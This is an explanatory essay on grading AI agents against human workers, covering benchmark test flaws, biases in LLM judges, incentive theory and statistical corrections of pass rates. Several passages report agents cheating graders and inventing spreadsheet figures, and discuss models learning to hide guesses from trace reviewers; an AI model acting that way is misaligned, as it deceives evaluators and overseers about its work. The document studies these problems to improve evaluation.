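OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public set as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken and the engineers judged 249 broken, which led OpenAI to estimate that about 30% of tasks were broken overall.

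Most of these flaws would penalize good work, because the tests checked for something unstated or the instructions were misleading. The engineers thought the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was too little testing, which lets bad work pass. About 25% of tasks were broken mainly in other ways. But the filter used records of failed attempts as part of its evidence, so it was probably better at finding tests that fail good work than tests that pass bad work.

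Leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task. It may have benefited from weak tests or guessed what a strict test required. Either way, its score is not a reliable measure of the share of bugs it fixed properly.

### Which error is larger on which tasks

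When a program grades tasks with a short, definite answer, false fails appear to be a larger problem than false passes, because a right number can appear in a form the program doesn't expect, while a wrong one rarely falls within 3% of the right one by chance. In the data-analysis study, having a language model read the reply eliminated most of these false fails. On web tasks, where success depends on what the agent did as well as what it said, using a language model replaced many false fails with false passes.

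For code, it is harder to say which error is larger, because both are large and the balance depends on the evaluator's standard. In METR's sample, false passes were far more common than false fails when the standard was whether a project would merge the change. The audit of SWE-Bench Pro suggests the opposite when the standard is only whether the code works. Benchmark makers can reduce both errors by putting more work into the grading criteria. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, after open-source maintainers spent 40 hours on each of 150 tasks. That is 6,000 hours, or about three years of work for one person. Cognition built the benchmark itself and also makes coding agents.

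For long reports, designs and spreadsheets, the evidence points mainly to false passes. The Center for AI Safety's judge more than doubled new models' success rates, agents have filled spreadsheets with invented figures, and many customer-service successes turned out to be corrupt. Long tasks also give an agent more time to find a way to cheat. Researchers have given less attention to good work that graders rejected, though some GPT-5 deliverables that lost to a professional's in GDPval turned out to be better on a second look.

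Of the studies here, only METR's merge study reviewed human work the same way as AI work, and only for small bug fixes in three projects. It measured how often maintainers reject human changes that they or their colleagues had once accepted, but not how often they accept bad human changes or how often automated tests wrongly pass or fail human code. The studies of web tasks, data analysis and cheating included no human workers. For those tasks, an evaluator can estimate how much a grader misjudges AI work, but not whether it misjudges human work as much.

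## Graders who treat AI and human work differently

Researchers can test whether graders treat AI and people alike by showing them identical work and changing only the label that names the author. The researchers don't need to know how good the work is. These experiments isolate the label's effect, which is one of three causes of unequal grades.

Suppose a lawyer fails more of an agent's lease tables than of a paralegal's. The lawyer may know or guess that an agent made them and trust them less. Or the lawyer may dislike something about them, such as a long note under every row, without wondering who wrote it. Even without treating the two differently, a lawyer who is too strict will fail more of the agent's tables if more of them are only just good enough. Hiding the author's name can remove only the first cause, and the lawyer may still guess.

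### Labels

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 versions of one short anecdote, each written in a different style by the French author Raymond Queneau. They had GPT-4 retell the anecdote in the same styles, then asked 556 people which version fitted each style better. Some people saw no author labels, some saw correct labels and some saw the labels swapped. Thirteen language models did the same task.

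| Share choosing GPT-4's version | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted human graders' choices by 13.7 percentage points and LLM judges' by 34.3. Leaving the true labels on would have a smaller effect, lowering the AI's results by 7.5 points with human graders and 19.6 with LLM judges. The LLM judges showed a similar bias when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame was not the main reason for their bias.

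Labelling work as AI-made doesn't always change how people rate it. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference in how people rated short stories labelled as human or AI work. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned statements about the author's job title and use of AI. On a standardised scale, a senior title raised the author's rated competence by 0.18, while disclosing AI use lowered it by 0.03, which is not distinguishable from zero.

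Familiarity with AI may explain this result, since 97.8% of the engineers used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues describe an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, in which reviewers who hadn't adopted AI rated engineers who used it 0.46 standard deviations less competent. Reviewers who had adopted AI barely penalized them. However, some of the Microsoft engineers may have overlooked the AI statement. The statement also described a person who had used AI as a tool, so the result may not apply to work that an agent did alone.

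LLM judges' ratings also depend on how much of the work they are told AI did. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, changed only the statement about how the authors had used AI, and had six AI reviewers rate the papers. No reviewer gave significantly different ratings when the statement disclosed AI help with writing, code or research. Three gave lower ratings when it disclosed that an AI agent had run the experiments, and all six did when it disclosed that AI had done everything.

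Even a small penalty can matter near a cut-off. When asked for a rating without a written review, Claude Sonnet 5.5 deducted an average of only 0.19 points out of 10 from papers with agent-run experiments. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers, with one paper at a time disclosing the use of an agent. For every 100 papers that would have been accepted, disclosure led to about 18 more rejections than a repeat review without it would have.

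In these studies, a label that revealed AI's role either counted against the work or made no detectable difference. An evaluator who leaves such labels on therefore risks underrating AI. Labels that name a particular model have less predictable effects. Leysen and colleagues cite a study in which LLM judges gave higher scores to text labelled as Claude's and lower scores to text labelled as Gemini's, regardless of which model had written it.

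### Why blinding can fail

*Blinding* means not telling the grader who did the work. The evaluator removes names and other identifying details from the files and shows the work in random order. This takes little effort and removes the effect of labels, but graders may still recognise AI work by its style, such as the long dashes in some of the GDPval deliverables.

Suppose graders take 10 points off any work they believe came from an AI. With accurate labels, AI work loses 10 points relative to human work. If the labels are gone but graders guess correctly 80% of the time, they will take 10 points off 80% of the AI work and 20% of the human work. AI will still lose 6 points relative to people. More generally, the bias is

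penalty × (2 × share of correct guesses − 1)

so it disappears only if graders guess no better than chance.

An evaluator can check whether blinding worked by asking graders to guess the author after they grade each piece. If they are right about half the time, it worked. If they do better, the evaluator still can't measure the penalty for AI work by comparing the grades of pieces they thought were human with those of pieces they thought were AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that when art had no labels, people tended to attribute the works they liked to human artists. Graders may therefore have guessed AI because they had given the piece a low grade, rather than graded it low because they thought it was AI.

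An evaluator can measure the penalty by randomly labeling work as AI or human, provided graders believe the labels. The evaluator can reduce the penalty by putting the AI and human work into the same format. This is easy for a lease table, where an assistant can copy the dates into a plain spreadsheet. It is harder for a report, because removing the writer's style may also remove some of what the client is paying for.

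### A preference for AI writing

A grader can favour one side's style without thinking about authorship. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked language models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a language model. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because some models tended to pick whichever description came first. The AI's description might have been better, so they also asked people to choose without knowing who wrote each one, and counted the models' preference for AI descriptions as bias only where it was stronger than people's.

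*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed data from the later published version of that study. Five language models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The evidence of bias was weaker for scientific abstracts. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 chose its own abstracts 77% of the time, but people also chose them 60% of the time, so GPT-4's abstracts may have been better than the originals.

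Language models may notice real signs of quality that people miss, but this is less plausible when the people are experts. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 105 researchers to compare unlabelled literature reviews on topics in their own fields. When the researchers compared a human review with an AI one and picked a winner, they chose the AI review only 23% of the time. They ranked the human reviews above those from nine AI systems.

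An LLM judge ranked the human reviews eighth out of ten, but it ranked the nine AI systems in almost the same order as the experts did, with only two adjacent pairs swapped. An evaluator who had tested the judge only on AI work would have thought it excellent.

A second LLM judge would not have exposed the problem. Two judges built on different models agreed with each other on overall usefulness about 75% of the time, but the main judge agreed with the experts only 61% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 86% of the time, so their judgments were not just a matter of taste. Zhao and colleagues improved the judge by showing it experts' verdicts on similar reviews, which raised its correlation with the experts from 0.47 to 0.79.

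Some LLM judges prefer AI writing, which makes AI look better than it is, but others don't. Models that compared Queneau's anecdotes with GPT-4's chose each about half the time when the texts were unlabelled, but strongly favoured the human versions when they were correctly labelled. Hiding the labels from an LLM judge can therefore remove a bias against AI or reverse it, depending on the task.

Rewriting the AI and human work in one style helps, but may not be enough. According to Żatuchin, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that this reduced LLM judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. An evaluator can also ask narrower questions. A judge asked to check each date in a table against the lease has less room to reward fluent writing than one asked which table is better.

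### Judges that grade their own work

A model acting as a judge may also favour its own work. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Some self-preference is justified, because a model that is good at a task should often rate its own answer highest.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with known answers to separate deserved from undeserved self-preference. They used mathematics problems that either the judge or another model got right, but not both. When the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, chose its own answer, it was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the judge still chose it over the other model's correct answer 86% of the time.

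Both figures are possible because most of the other models were weak, so the judge was rarely the one that was wrong. Suppose the judge always chooses its own answer when it is right, and it is right in 95 of 100 such cases. It will choose itself about 99 times (95 + 0.86 × 5), which is close to the correct 95. Now suppose it is compared with an equally good person, so each is right in 50 cases. If the judge treats the person's answers as it treated the other models', it will choose itself 93 times (50 + 0.86 × 50). Self-preference that barely matters against a weak opponent could therefore make an AI look far better than a person who is just as good. In the same study, judges that reasoned at length before judging showed less undeserved self-preference.

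A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it doesn't understand the question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers to the same questions. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answers over correct ones 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Only about half of the earlier self-preference results that Roytburg and colleagues checked remained statistically significant.

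Other studies also differ on how common self-preference is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found it in every LLM judge it tested on medical answers. On average, the judges ranked their own answers 0.3 to 2.9 places higher than outside judges did. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality. In the data on product descriptions, abstracts and film summaries, Żatuchin estimated that models chose their own text only 1.9 points more often than expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

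This debate matters less than it seems to when AI is compared with people, because the control that Roytburg and colleagues used subtracts any preference a judge has for AI answers in general. If a judge favoured every model's wrong answers equally over a person's correct ones, the control would show no self-preference, but people would still lose unfairly. Choosing a judge from a developer whose models aren't in the test also removes self-preference but not a shared preference for AI writing. To detect both preferences, experts have to grade a sample of AI and human work without being told which is which, and the evaluator has to compare their grades with the judge's.

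### The right order on the wrong scale

Even a judge with no preference for either side can distort a comparison if its scale is off. *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, by Lyu and Thompson, gives an example in which a worker with paralegal experience rates five case summaries and a judge rates the same five:

| | Summary A | B | C | D | E | Share scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 60% |
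| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0% |

The judge's ranking is perfect, but someone who wants to know how many summaries are usable without edits will get the wrong answer. An evaluator who checked only the ranking would not notice this error.

Lyu and Thompson tested whether real judges have this problem, using the 45,796 ratings from the survey by Mertens and colleagues. They compared 33 judges, each a different combination of model, prompt and settings, with 4,501 ratings they had set aside for testing. For pairs of answers to the same task that a worker had rated differently, they counted how often each judge ranked the answers in the same order as the worker had, with half credit for ties. On this measure, 25 judges scored at least 60%, and the best scored 65.8%. A simple program trained to predict ratings from the words in an answer scored 64.3%, so ranking answers this well may not require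 much understanding of the work.

Workers considered 61.1% of the answers acceptable. The AI judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3. How well a judge ranked answers hardly predicted how many it accepted. Opus and a specially trained version of Alibaba's Qwen model ranked answers almost equally well, at 59.5% and 59.6%, but Qwen accepted about 90% of them. A judge can also get the average score nearly right and the acceptance rate wrong. GPT-OSS-120B scored answers only 0.12 points too high on average, but it accepted 78.4% because it gave too many scores close to the pass mark.

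The way the evaluator presents the answers also matters. The trained Qwen judge accepted about 90% of answers when it scored them one at a time, but 51% when it saw all the answers to a task together, along with a worked example. Its ranking improved from 59.6% to 65.8%, but its average score for each task became less accurate, and the correlation with workers' averages fell from 0.22 to 0.10. It was probably scoring the answers mostly relative to each other, so the best of five poor answers could still score well.

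This study included only AI answers, so it can't show whether the judges would misjudge human work by the same amount. Even if they did, the error could reverse a comparison between AI and human work. Suppose the pass mark is 7 and ten tables made by agents all deserve a 7 or 8, while five tables made by paralegals deserve a 9 and another five deserve a 5. All of the agents' tables and half of the paralegals' should pass. A judge that scores every table two points too low will pass none of the agents' tables but still pass half of the paralegals'.

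A strict judge therefore hurts the side with more work just above the pass mark, and a lenient judge helps the side with more work just below it. Something similar seems to have happened in peer review. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that reviews written with AI help appeared to favour papers written with AI help, but this effect disappeared among papers of similar quality. The AI-aided reviews were lenient to weak papers in general, and more of the AI-aided papers were weak.

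The worst design uses different graders for AI and human work. If Opus graded the AI answers and workers graded the human ones, and the two sets were equally good, the human answers would score 58 points higher. A more lenient judge in place of Opus could make the AI answers score higher instead.

*Calibration* can correct the scale. The evaluator collects human ratings for some of the work, measures how often people accept work at each of the judge's scores, and uses those rates in place of the judge's own pass mark. When Lyu and Thompson did this, the estimated acceptance rate was within 0.1 points of the workers' rate. Correcting only the judges' average scores worked much less well, with a typical error of 10.7 points in the acceptance rate, because the corrected scores cluster around the average and too few of them reach the pass mark.

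However, Lyu and Thompson got a similarly accurate overall rate by ignoring the judge and using the acceptance rate from the human ratings. So an accurate overall rate doesn't show that the judge can distinguish acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. A correction based on AI work may also be wrong for human work, so comparing the two requires human ratings of both.

Lyu and Thompson recommend testing judges on the number the evaluator plans to report. When they chose the judge that ranked best on half the tasks, its acceptance rate on the other half was off by an average of 10.5 points. Choosing the judge with the most accurate acceptance rate cut the error to 5.8 points, with hardly any loss in ranking.

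### People who know that an AI will grade them

A grader can also change the work itself. In November 2024, Almog, Lippman and Martin paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs (*When an AI Judges Your Work*, 2026). They told half the participants that ChatGPT would evaluate their captions and the other half that a graduate student would. Each caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned a $1 bonus. Participants competed only with others who had the same evaluator, so expecting a lenient grader gave them no reason to try less hard.

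| | Expected a person | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from graduate students, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

ChatGPT and three graduate students graded all the captions. ChatGPT gave lower grades to the people who expected ChatGPT to grade them, but the students gave them slightly higher grades. Length largely explains the disagreement. An extra 100 characters raised the students' grades by about one point and ChatGPT's by half a point. The group that expected ChatGPT wrote 22 more characters, which added about 0.22 points to their grades from the students. Without that extra length, the students would have graded them about 0.12 points lower than the other group. Almog and colleagues estimate that,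 at equal length, the captions from the group that expected ChatGPT were worse by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, depending on who graded them.

Whether to adjust grades for length depends on what the captions are for. A client who wants detail may be happy with longer captions, and the students' unadjusted grades suggest the work was no worse overall. But a client with limited space would get less from each line.

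In a comparison between AI and people, the direction of the bias depends on who does the final grading. Telling people that ChatGPT will grade their work would lower the human score by 0.27 points if ChatGPT graded everything, making AI look better, but would raise it by 0.10 points if the students did the grading. The extra pasting also suggests that more of the human baseline would be AI work.

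The experiment used one short task and a model that is now old, so the effects may differ for a lawyer working on a contract. Still, an evaluator can avoid the problem by recreating the conditions of the job. If a senior lawyer would normally check the lease table, the evaluator should have a senior lawyer grade it and should tell the paralegals this in advance. Agents can also behave differently depending on what they know about the grading, so their instructions should describe the same reviewer.

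## Using both kinds of evidence and correcting for error

An evaluator who has both a finished lease table and a record of how the worker made it must decide whether the record is worth reading. Holmstrom (1979) studied a similar question about pay in *Moral hazard and observability*. In that study, an employer sees the result of an employee's work but not the effort behind it. Since the result also depends on luck, the employer can only infer the effort. Holmstrom asked when a further signal, such as a supervisor's report, would allow a better contract.

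The answer, now known as the *informativeness principle*, is that a signal is valuable if and only if it says something about effort that the result does not. Let x be the result, y the signal and e the effort. The signal is worthless when the probability of seeing x and y together has the form

f(x, y; e) = g(x, y) × h(x; e)

If an employer can learn more about a worker's effort from a signal and the result together than from the result alone, some contract that uses the signal leaves both sides better off. Holmstrom's example is a repairer whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If the machine can also break down because of a part outside the repairer's control, the employer should find out which part failed.

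In evaluation, true performance takes the place of effort as the thing to be inferred. Suppose careful workers always return a perfect lease table, while careless ones guess four of the dates, each with an 85% chance of being right. A careless worker's table will then be perfect 52% of the time (0.85⁴). If half of all workers are careful, seeing a perfect table raises the probability that the worker was careful from 50% to only 66%. A log showing whether the worker opened all 40 files would add a lot of evidence about that. But if the client needs only these 40 dates, and somebody has checked every row against the leases, the log adds no information about the quality of the table.

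Holmstrom's result assumes that the signal costs nothing to obtain and use. It also doesn't show how much a signal is worth. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) note in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* that this makes it hard to weigh the benefits of a more precise signal against its cost. Holmstrom suggested saving money by checking only when the result is bad, or by checking at random. An evaluator who wants to correct a pass rate needs the random checks, because a grader who reads traces only after a table fails will find good tables that wrongly failed but miss any bad ones that passed.

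### When the grade becomes a target

A signal can also lose its value when people act on it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees who have several tasks, or one task with several sides. In its main model, the burden on the employee depends only on total effort, so a reward for one activity draws effort away from the others. The paper gives the example of paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure.

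Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the harder it is to measure some parts of a job, the weaker the reward should be for the part that is measured. They also found that a fixed wage is sometimes best, even when the employer can measure part of the job well. Suppose a paralegal has ten hours to find termination dates and flag clauses that let the tenant leave early. If the grade counts only the dates, the paralegal will do best by spending all ten hours on them. A process checklist can cause the same problem by drawing effort away from whatever it leaves out.

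Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that contracts based on something other than what the employer values generally give imperfect incentives, even if the employee doesn't mind risk. How well they work depends on how the measure relates to the employer's goal, and that relationship can change once workers know the measure counts. Suppose 95% of careful workers open every lease, but only 30% of careless ones do. If half of all workers are careful, a complete log raises the chance that a worker was careful from 50% to 76%. But careless workers who know that the log counts can open every lease and close it again. If 95% of them do so, the chance stays at 50% even when the log is complete.

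AI developers could destroy the value of a trace in the same way by training a model to get good grades for it, which rewards anything that makes the trace look better to the grader. The model might learn to do a missing step, but it might also learn to stop admitting in its written reasoning that it guessed. Evaluators should therefore find out whether the developer trained the model this way. Checking the agent's account against its recorded actions would help, but even the actions can mislead if the agent has learned to open files it doesn't use.

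Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, applied the multitask model to AI benchmarks, with the benchmark's designer as the employer and an AI developer as the employee. For a benchmark with a single item, the best weight is

weight = w × x ÷ (x + r × s)

Here w is the item's value to society, x is how easily developers can improve performance on it, s is the noise in its score, and r is how much developers dislike risk. If w, x and r are all 1, an item with noise of 0.25 should get a weight of 0.8, and one with noise of 1 should get 0.5. This suggests giving less weight to a noisy process grade. But the model assumes a higher expected score is a real benefit, so it doesn't cover scores that rise because an agent cheats or opens files for show.

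### Holding people to account for process or results

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested how people perform when they know how they will be judged. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to answer for the accuracy of their forecasts, for their process or for both equally. Over ten months, participants could forecast up to 137 political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All three groups received the same advice on good forecasting.

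The process score had two halves. One measured habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other came from trained forecasters, who rated the participants' written explanations.

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts in each group and gave them *Brier scores*, which measure the squared gap between forecasts and events and range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

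| What forecasters answered for | Brier score | Equivalent constant probability for the right answer to a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

People who were accountable for their process made less accurate forecasts, even though their process score rewarded habits that had predicted accuracy. However, their explanations did more to improve the forecasts of people who read them. Feedback may explain some of the accuracy gap, since the process group learned how events turned out but did not get detailed accuracy scores until the end. Chang and colleagues also note that they tested only one version of each kind of accountability.

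The evidence on simpler tasks is mixed. de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that holding people accountable for their process improved their judgements when each clue contributed separately to the answer, but not when the clues interacted. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found no benefit on either kind of task. In one of their experiments, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous pictured bugs were, and some had to justify 20 of their 250 practice estimates. Justifying the estimates lowered people's confidence in them but did not change people's accuracy or method.

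These experiments concern how accountability affects the work, not how well a grader can judge it afterwards. They still matter for a human baseline, because telling people that someone will grade their process may change how well they perform. Paralegals might copy dates more carefully or no differently, and advisers might make worse rent forecasts.

### Three ways to combine the grades

An evaluator can combine output and process evidence by averaging the two grades, using the process as a *gate* that cancels credit when a worker breaks a critical rule, or grading every output and thoroughly reviewing a random sample. The choice of method can change which of two workers is rated higher.

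Suppose agents X and Y each make 100 lease tables. A quick check passes or fails each table, and a checklist scores the process out of 100. The critical rule is that an agent must open a lease before entering a date from it. A thorough reviewer compares every row with the leases, and the client requires all 40 dates to be right.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tables that pass the quick check | 80 | 70 |
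| Average process score | 90 | 70 |
| Passing tables that break the critical rule | 30 | 5 |
| **Equal-weight average of output and process** | **85** | **70** |
| **Passes left after the gate** | **50** | **65** |
| **Correct tables, according to thorough review** | **72** | **72** |

X scores higher on the average and Y scores higher under the gate, but they are level under the thorough review, with 72 correct tables each. The quick check passed 80 of X's tables, but 8 of those contain a wrong date. It passed 70 of Y's tables, including 3 with a wrong date, and failed another 5 in which every date was right. The table shows what a review of all 200 tables would find, and reviewing a sample would give an estimate of those results.

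Different weights would not change the first result, because X scores higher on both output and process. X follows most of the checklist, so its good marks for minor steps hide its habit of guessing. An average makes sense when doing well on one thing makes up for doing badly on another, as when a report is slightly less thorough but much clearer.

A gate makes sense when nothing can make up for the breach, such as when an agent uploads confidential leases to a public website. Holmstrom showed that a contract using a signal sorted into just two categories can improve on one that ignores the signal, and noted that such contracts are simpler to administer. But this doesn't justify reducing the grade to zero for every breach. If X's client cares only about the dates, the gate rejects many correct tables. Gates also magnify the effect of the process grader's mistakes, as they did in the customer-service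 studies, so an evaluator should keep them for a few serious rules.

A random sample shows how far the less thorough grades depart from whatever standard the evaluator chooses. If the client wanted every date to come from an opened lease, the thorough reviewer could apply that rule too, and Y would score higher.

Random reviews can also discourage people from taking shortcuts. If skipping four leases saves a paralegal $50 worth of time and a reviewer checks 5% of tables, any penalty above $1,000 ($50 ÷ 0.05) makes skipping cost more than it saves on average. Holmstrom noted that with a precise check and high enough penalties, even very rare checks would be enough. Employers can't impose unlimited penalties, and an evaluator can't fine an AI agent, so for agents the main use of the sample is to correct the estimate.

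### Correcting the pass rate

The thorough reviews supply the two error rates in the misclassification formula, the false-pass rate *a* and the false-fail rate *b*. The evaluator can then run the formula backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

This correction is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after two researchers who published it in 1978. To compare agents with paralegals, the evaluator should:

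1. Draw a random sample of tables from each group.
2. Have a reviewer check them thoroughly, by the same standard and without knowing who made which.
3. Calculate *a* as the share of bad tables that the quick grader passed, and *b* as the share of good tables that it failed, separately for each group.
4. Apply the formula to each group's pass rate.

In the earlier example of unequal error, the agents scored 66% and the paralegals 56%, although 60% of each group's tables were good. The correction recovers the right answer:

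| | Observed rate | a | b | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 66% | 0.30 | 0.10 | (0.66 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 60% |
| Paralegals | 56% | 0.05 | 0.10 | (0.56 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 60% |

Pooling the two samples to save money would widen the false gap between the agents and the paralegals from 10 points to 14. The evaluator would apply the same false-pass rate, 0.175, to both groups, and the corrected rates would be 67% for the agents and 53% for the paralegals. The gap would widen because the correction divides it by 1 − a − b without removing its cause.

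This problem also arises between AI models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. An LLM judge, Mistral Large, graded both models' answers, and Fiedler applied several corrections:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% confidence interval |
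|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, with separate samples | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer much worse, and its confidence interval did not reveal the error. Using separate error rates removed most of the bias but left an interval too wide to be useful. The last method identified the right winner but overstated the lead so much that its interval excluded the true value. The underlying problem was that the judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, where 1 − a − b was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

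Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates and 1 − a − b for each model, the difference between the models, and the uncertainty in all of these. When two models are nearly tied, applying the same correction to both can create a false winner, even if the difference looks small. People and AI may differ more in their mistakes than two language models do, so using the same error rates for people and AI is harder to justify.

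### How much uncertainty the correction adds

Dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies noise as well as differences, and the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. If *q* is the observed pass rate, *p* the corrected rate, *n* the number of quick grades, and *m₀* and *m₁* the numbers of bad and good tables in the thorough sample, then

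variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² × b(1 − b)/m₁] ÷ (1 − a − b)²

Suppose a quick grader marks 1,000 of the agents' tables, and another 200 get both a quick grade and a thorough review. If 120 of those 200 are good, the agents' corrected rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 9.9 points. The uncorrected rate of 66% has a margin of only 2.9 points, but that margin doesn't account for the grader's bias. Even with quick grades for a million tables, the corrected rate would have a margin of 8.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 thoroughly reviewed tables.

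The formula can also produce impossible answers. If the observed pass rate is 25% and the estimated false-pass rate is 30%, the corrected rate will be negative. Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at 0% and 100%, but an evaluator who gets such a result should also check whether the error rates came from similar work.

Evaluators can estimate the uncertainty by simulation instead. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs drawn from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers redrew the 82 papers and both error rates at random 10,000 times, corrected the estimate each time, and took the middle 95% of the results. They redrew whole papers to account for any resemblance between pairs from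 the same paper. The researchers acknowledge that the correction assumes the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs.

### Prediction-powered inference

In the lease example, the formula uses the 200 thoroughly reviewed tables only to estimate error rates, although they also provide a direct estimate of the share of good work. If the evaluator ignored the quick grades and reported the share of those 200 tables that were good, the margin for the agents would be 6.8 points instead of 9.9.

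*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, uses both. It treats the quick grade as a prediction of the thorough one and subtracts the average mistake:

corrected rate = quick pass rate on the 1,000 tables − (quick pass rate in the sample − true rate in the sample)

If the quick grader passes 66% of the agents' sampled tables and 60% are good, the evaluator subtracts 6 points. For the paralegals, the figures are 56% and 60%, so the evaluator adds 4 points. The same method works for average ratings and doesn't require calculating separate rates of false passes and false fails.

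Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the true rate in the sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the two quick pass rates:

corrected rate = true rate in the sample + λ × (quick pass rate on the 1,000 tables − quick pass rate in the sample)

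If λ is 1, this is ordinary PPI. If λ is 0, it ignores the quick grades altogether. The best value depends on how well the quick grader predicts the thorough review, and in this example it is about 0.53 for the agents and 0.69 for the paralegals. With 1,000 quick grades and 200 thorough reviews for each group, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Agents | Paralegals | Agents' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
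| Quick grades, uncorrected | 66% ± 2.9 | 56% ± 3.1 | 10 ± 4.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 60% ± 9.9 | 60% ± 5.7 | 0 ± 11.4 |
| Thorough reviews alone | 60% ± 6.8 | 60% ± 6.8 | 0 ± 9.6 |
| PPI | 60% ± 6.5 | 60% ± 5.0 | 0 ± 8.2 |
| PPI++ | 60% ± 5.6 | 60% ± 4.4 | 0 ± 7.1 |

PPI requires the thoroughly reviewed tables to be typical of the rest, while the Rogan–Gladen formula requires only that the grader's error rates be the same for both. Lee and colleagues showed that the formula remains unbiased even if the sample contains a different share of good work, as long as the grader's mistakes depend only on whether the work is good. If an evaluator deliberately reviews equal numbers of good and bad tables, or reuses a sample from an easier set of leases, PPI can be biased when the formula is not. With a fresh random sample from each group, PPI++ is usually the better choice.

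Evaluators can also use PPI to measure the value of a trace. Suppose a program searches the agents' logs for unopened leases and fails any table that contains a date from one. If this check cuts the false-pass rate from 30% to 5% and leaves the false-fail rate at 10%, the margin for the agents under PPI++ falls from 5.6 points to 4.4. Without the log, the evaluator would need about 345 thorough reviews instead of 200 to get the same precision. If a thorough review takes an hour, the log saves about 145 hours, which the evaluator can compare with the effort of searching it.

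The paralegals may have no log to search, but this doesn't bias the comparison, because the evaluator uses each group's thoroughly reviewed sample to correct whatever quick grades that group received. The evaluator must apply the same standard to both groups in the thorough reviews. If that standard includes opening every lease, the evaluator also has to record the sampled paralegals as they work.

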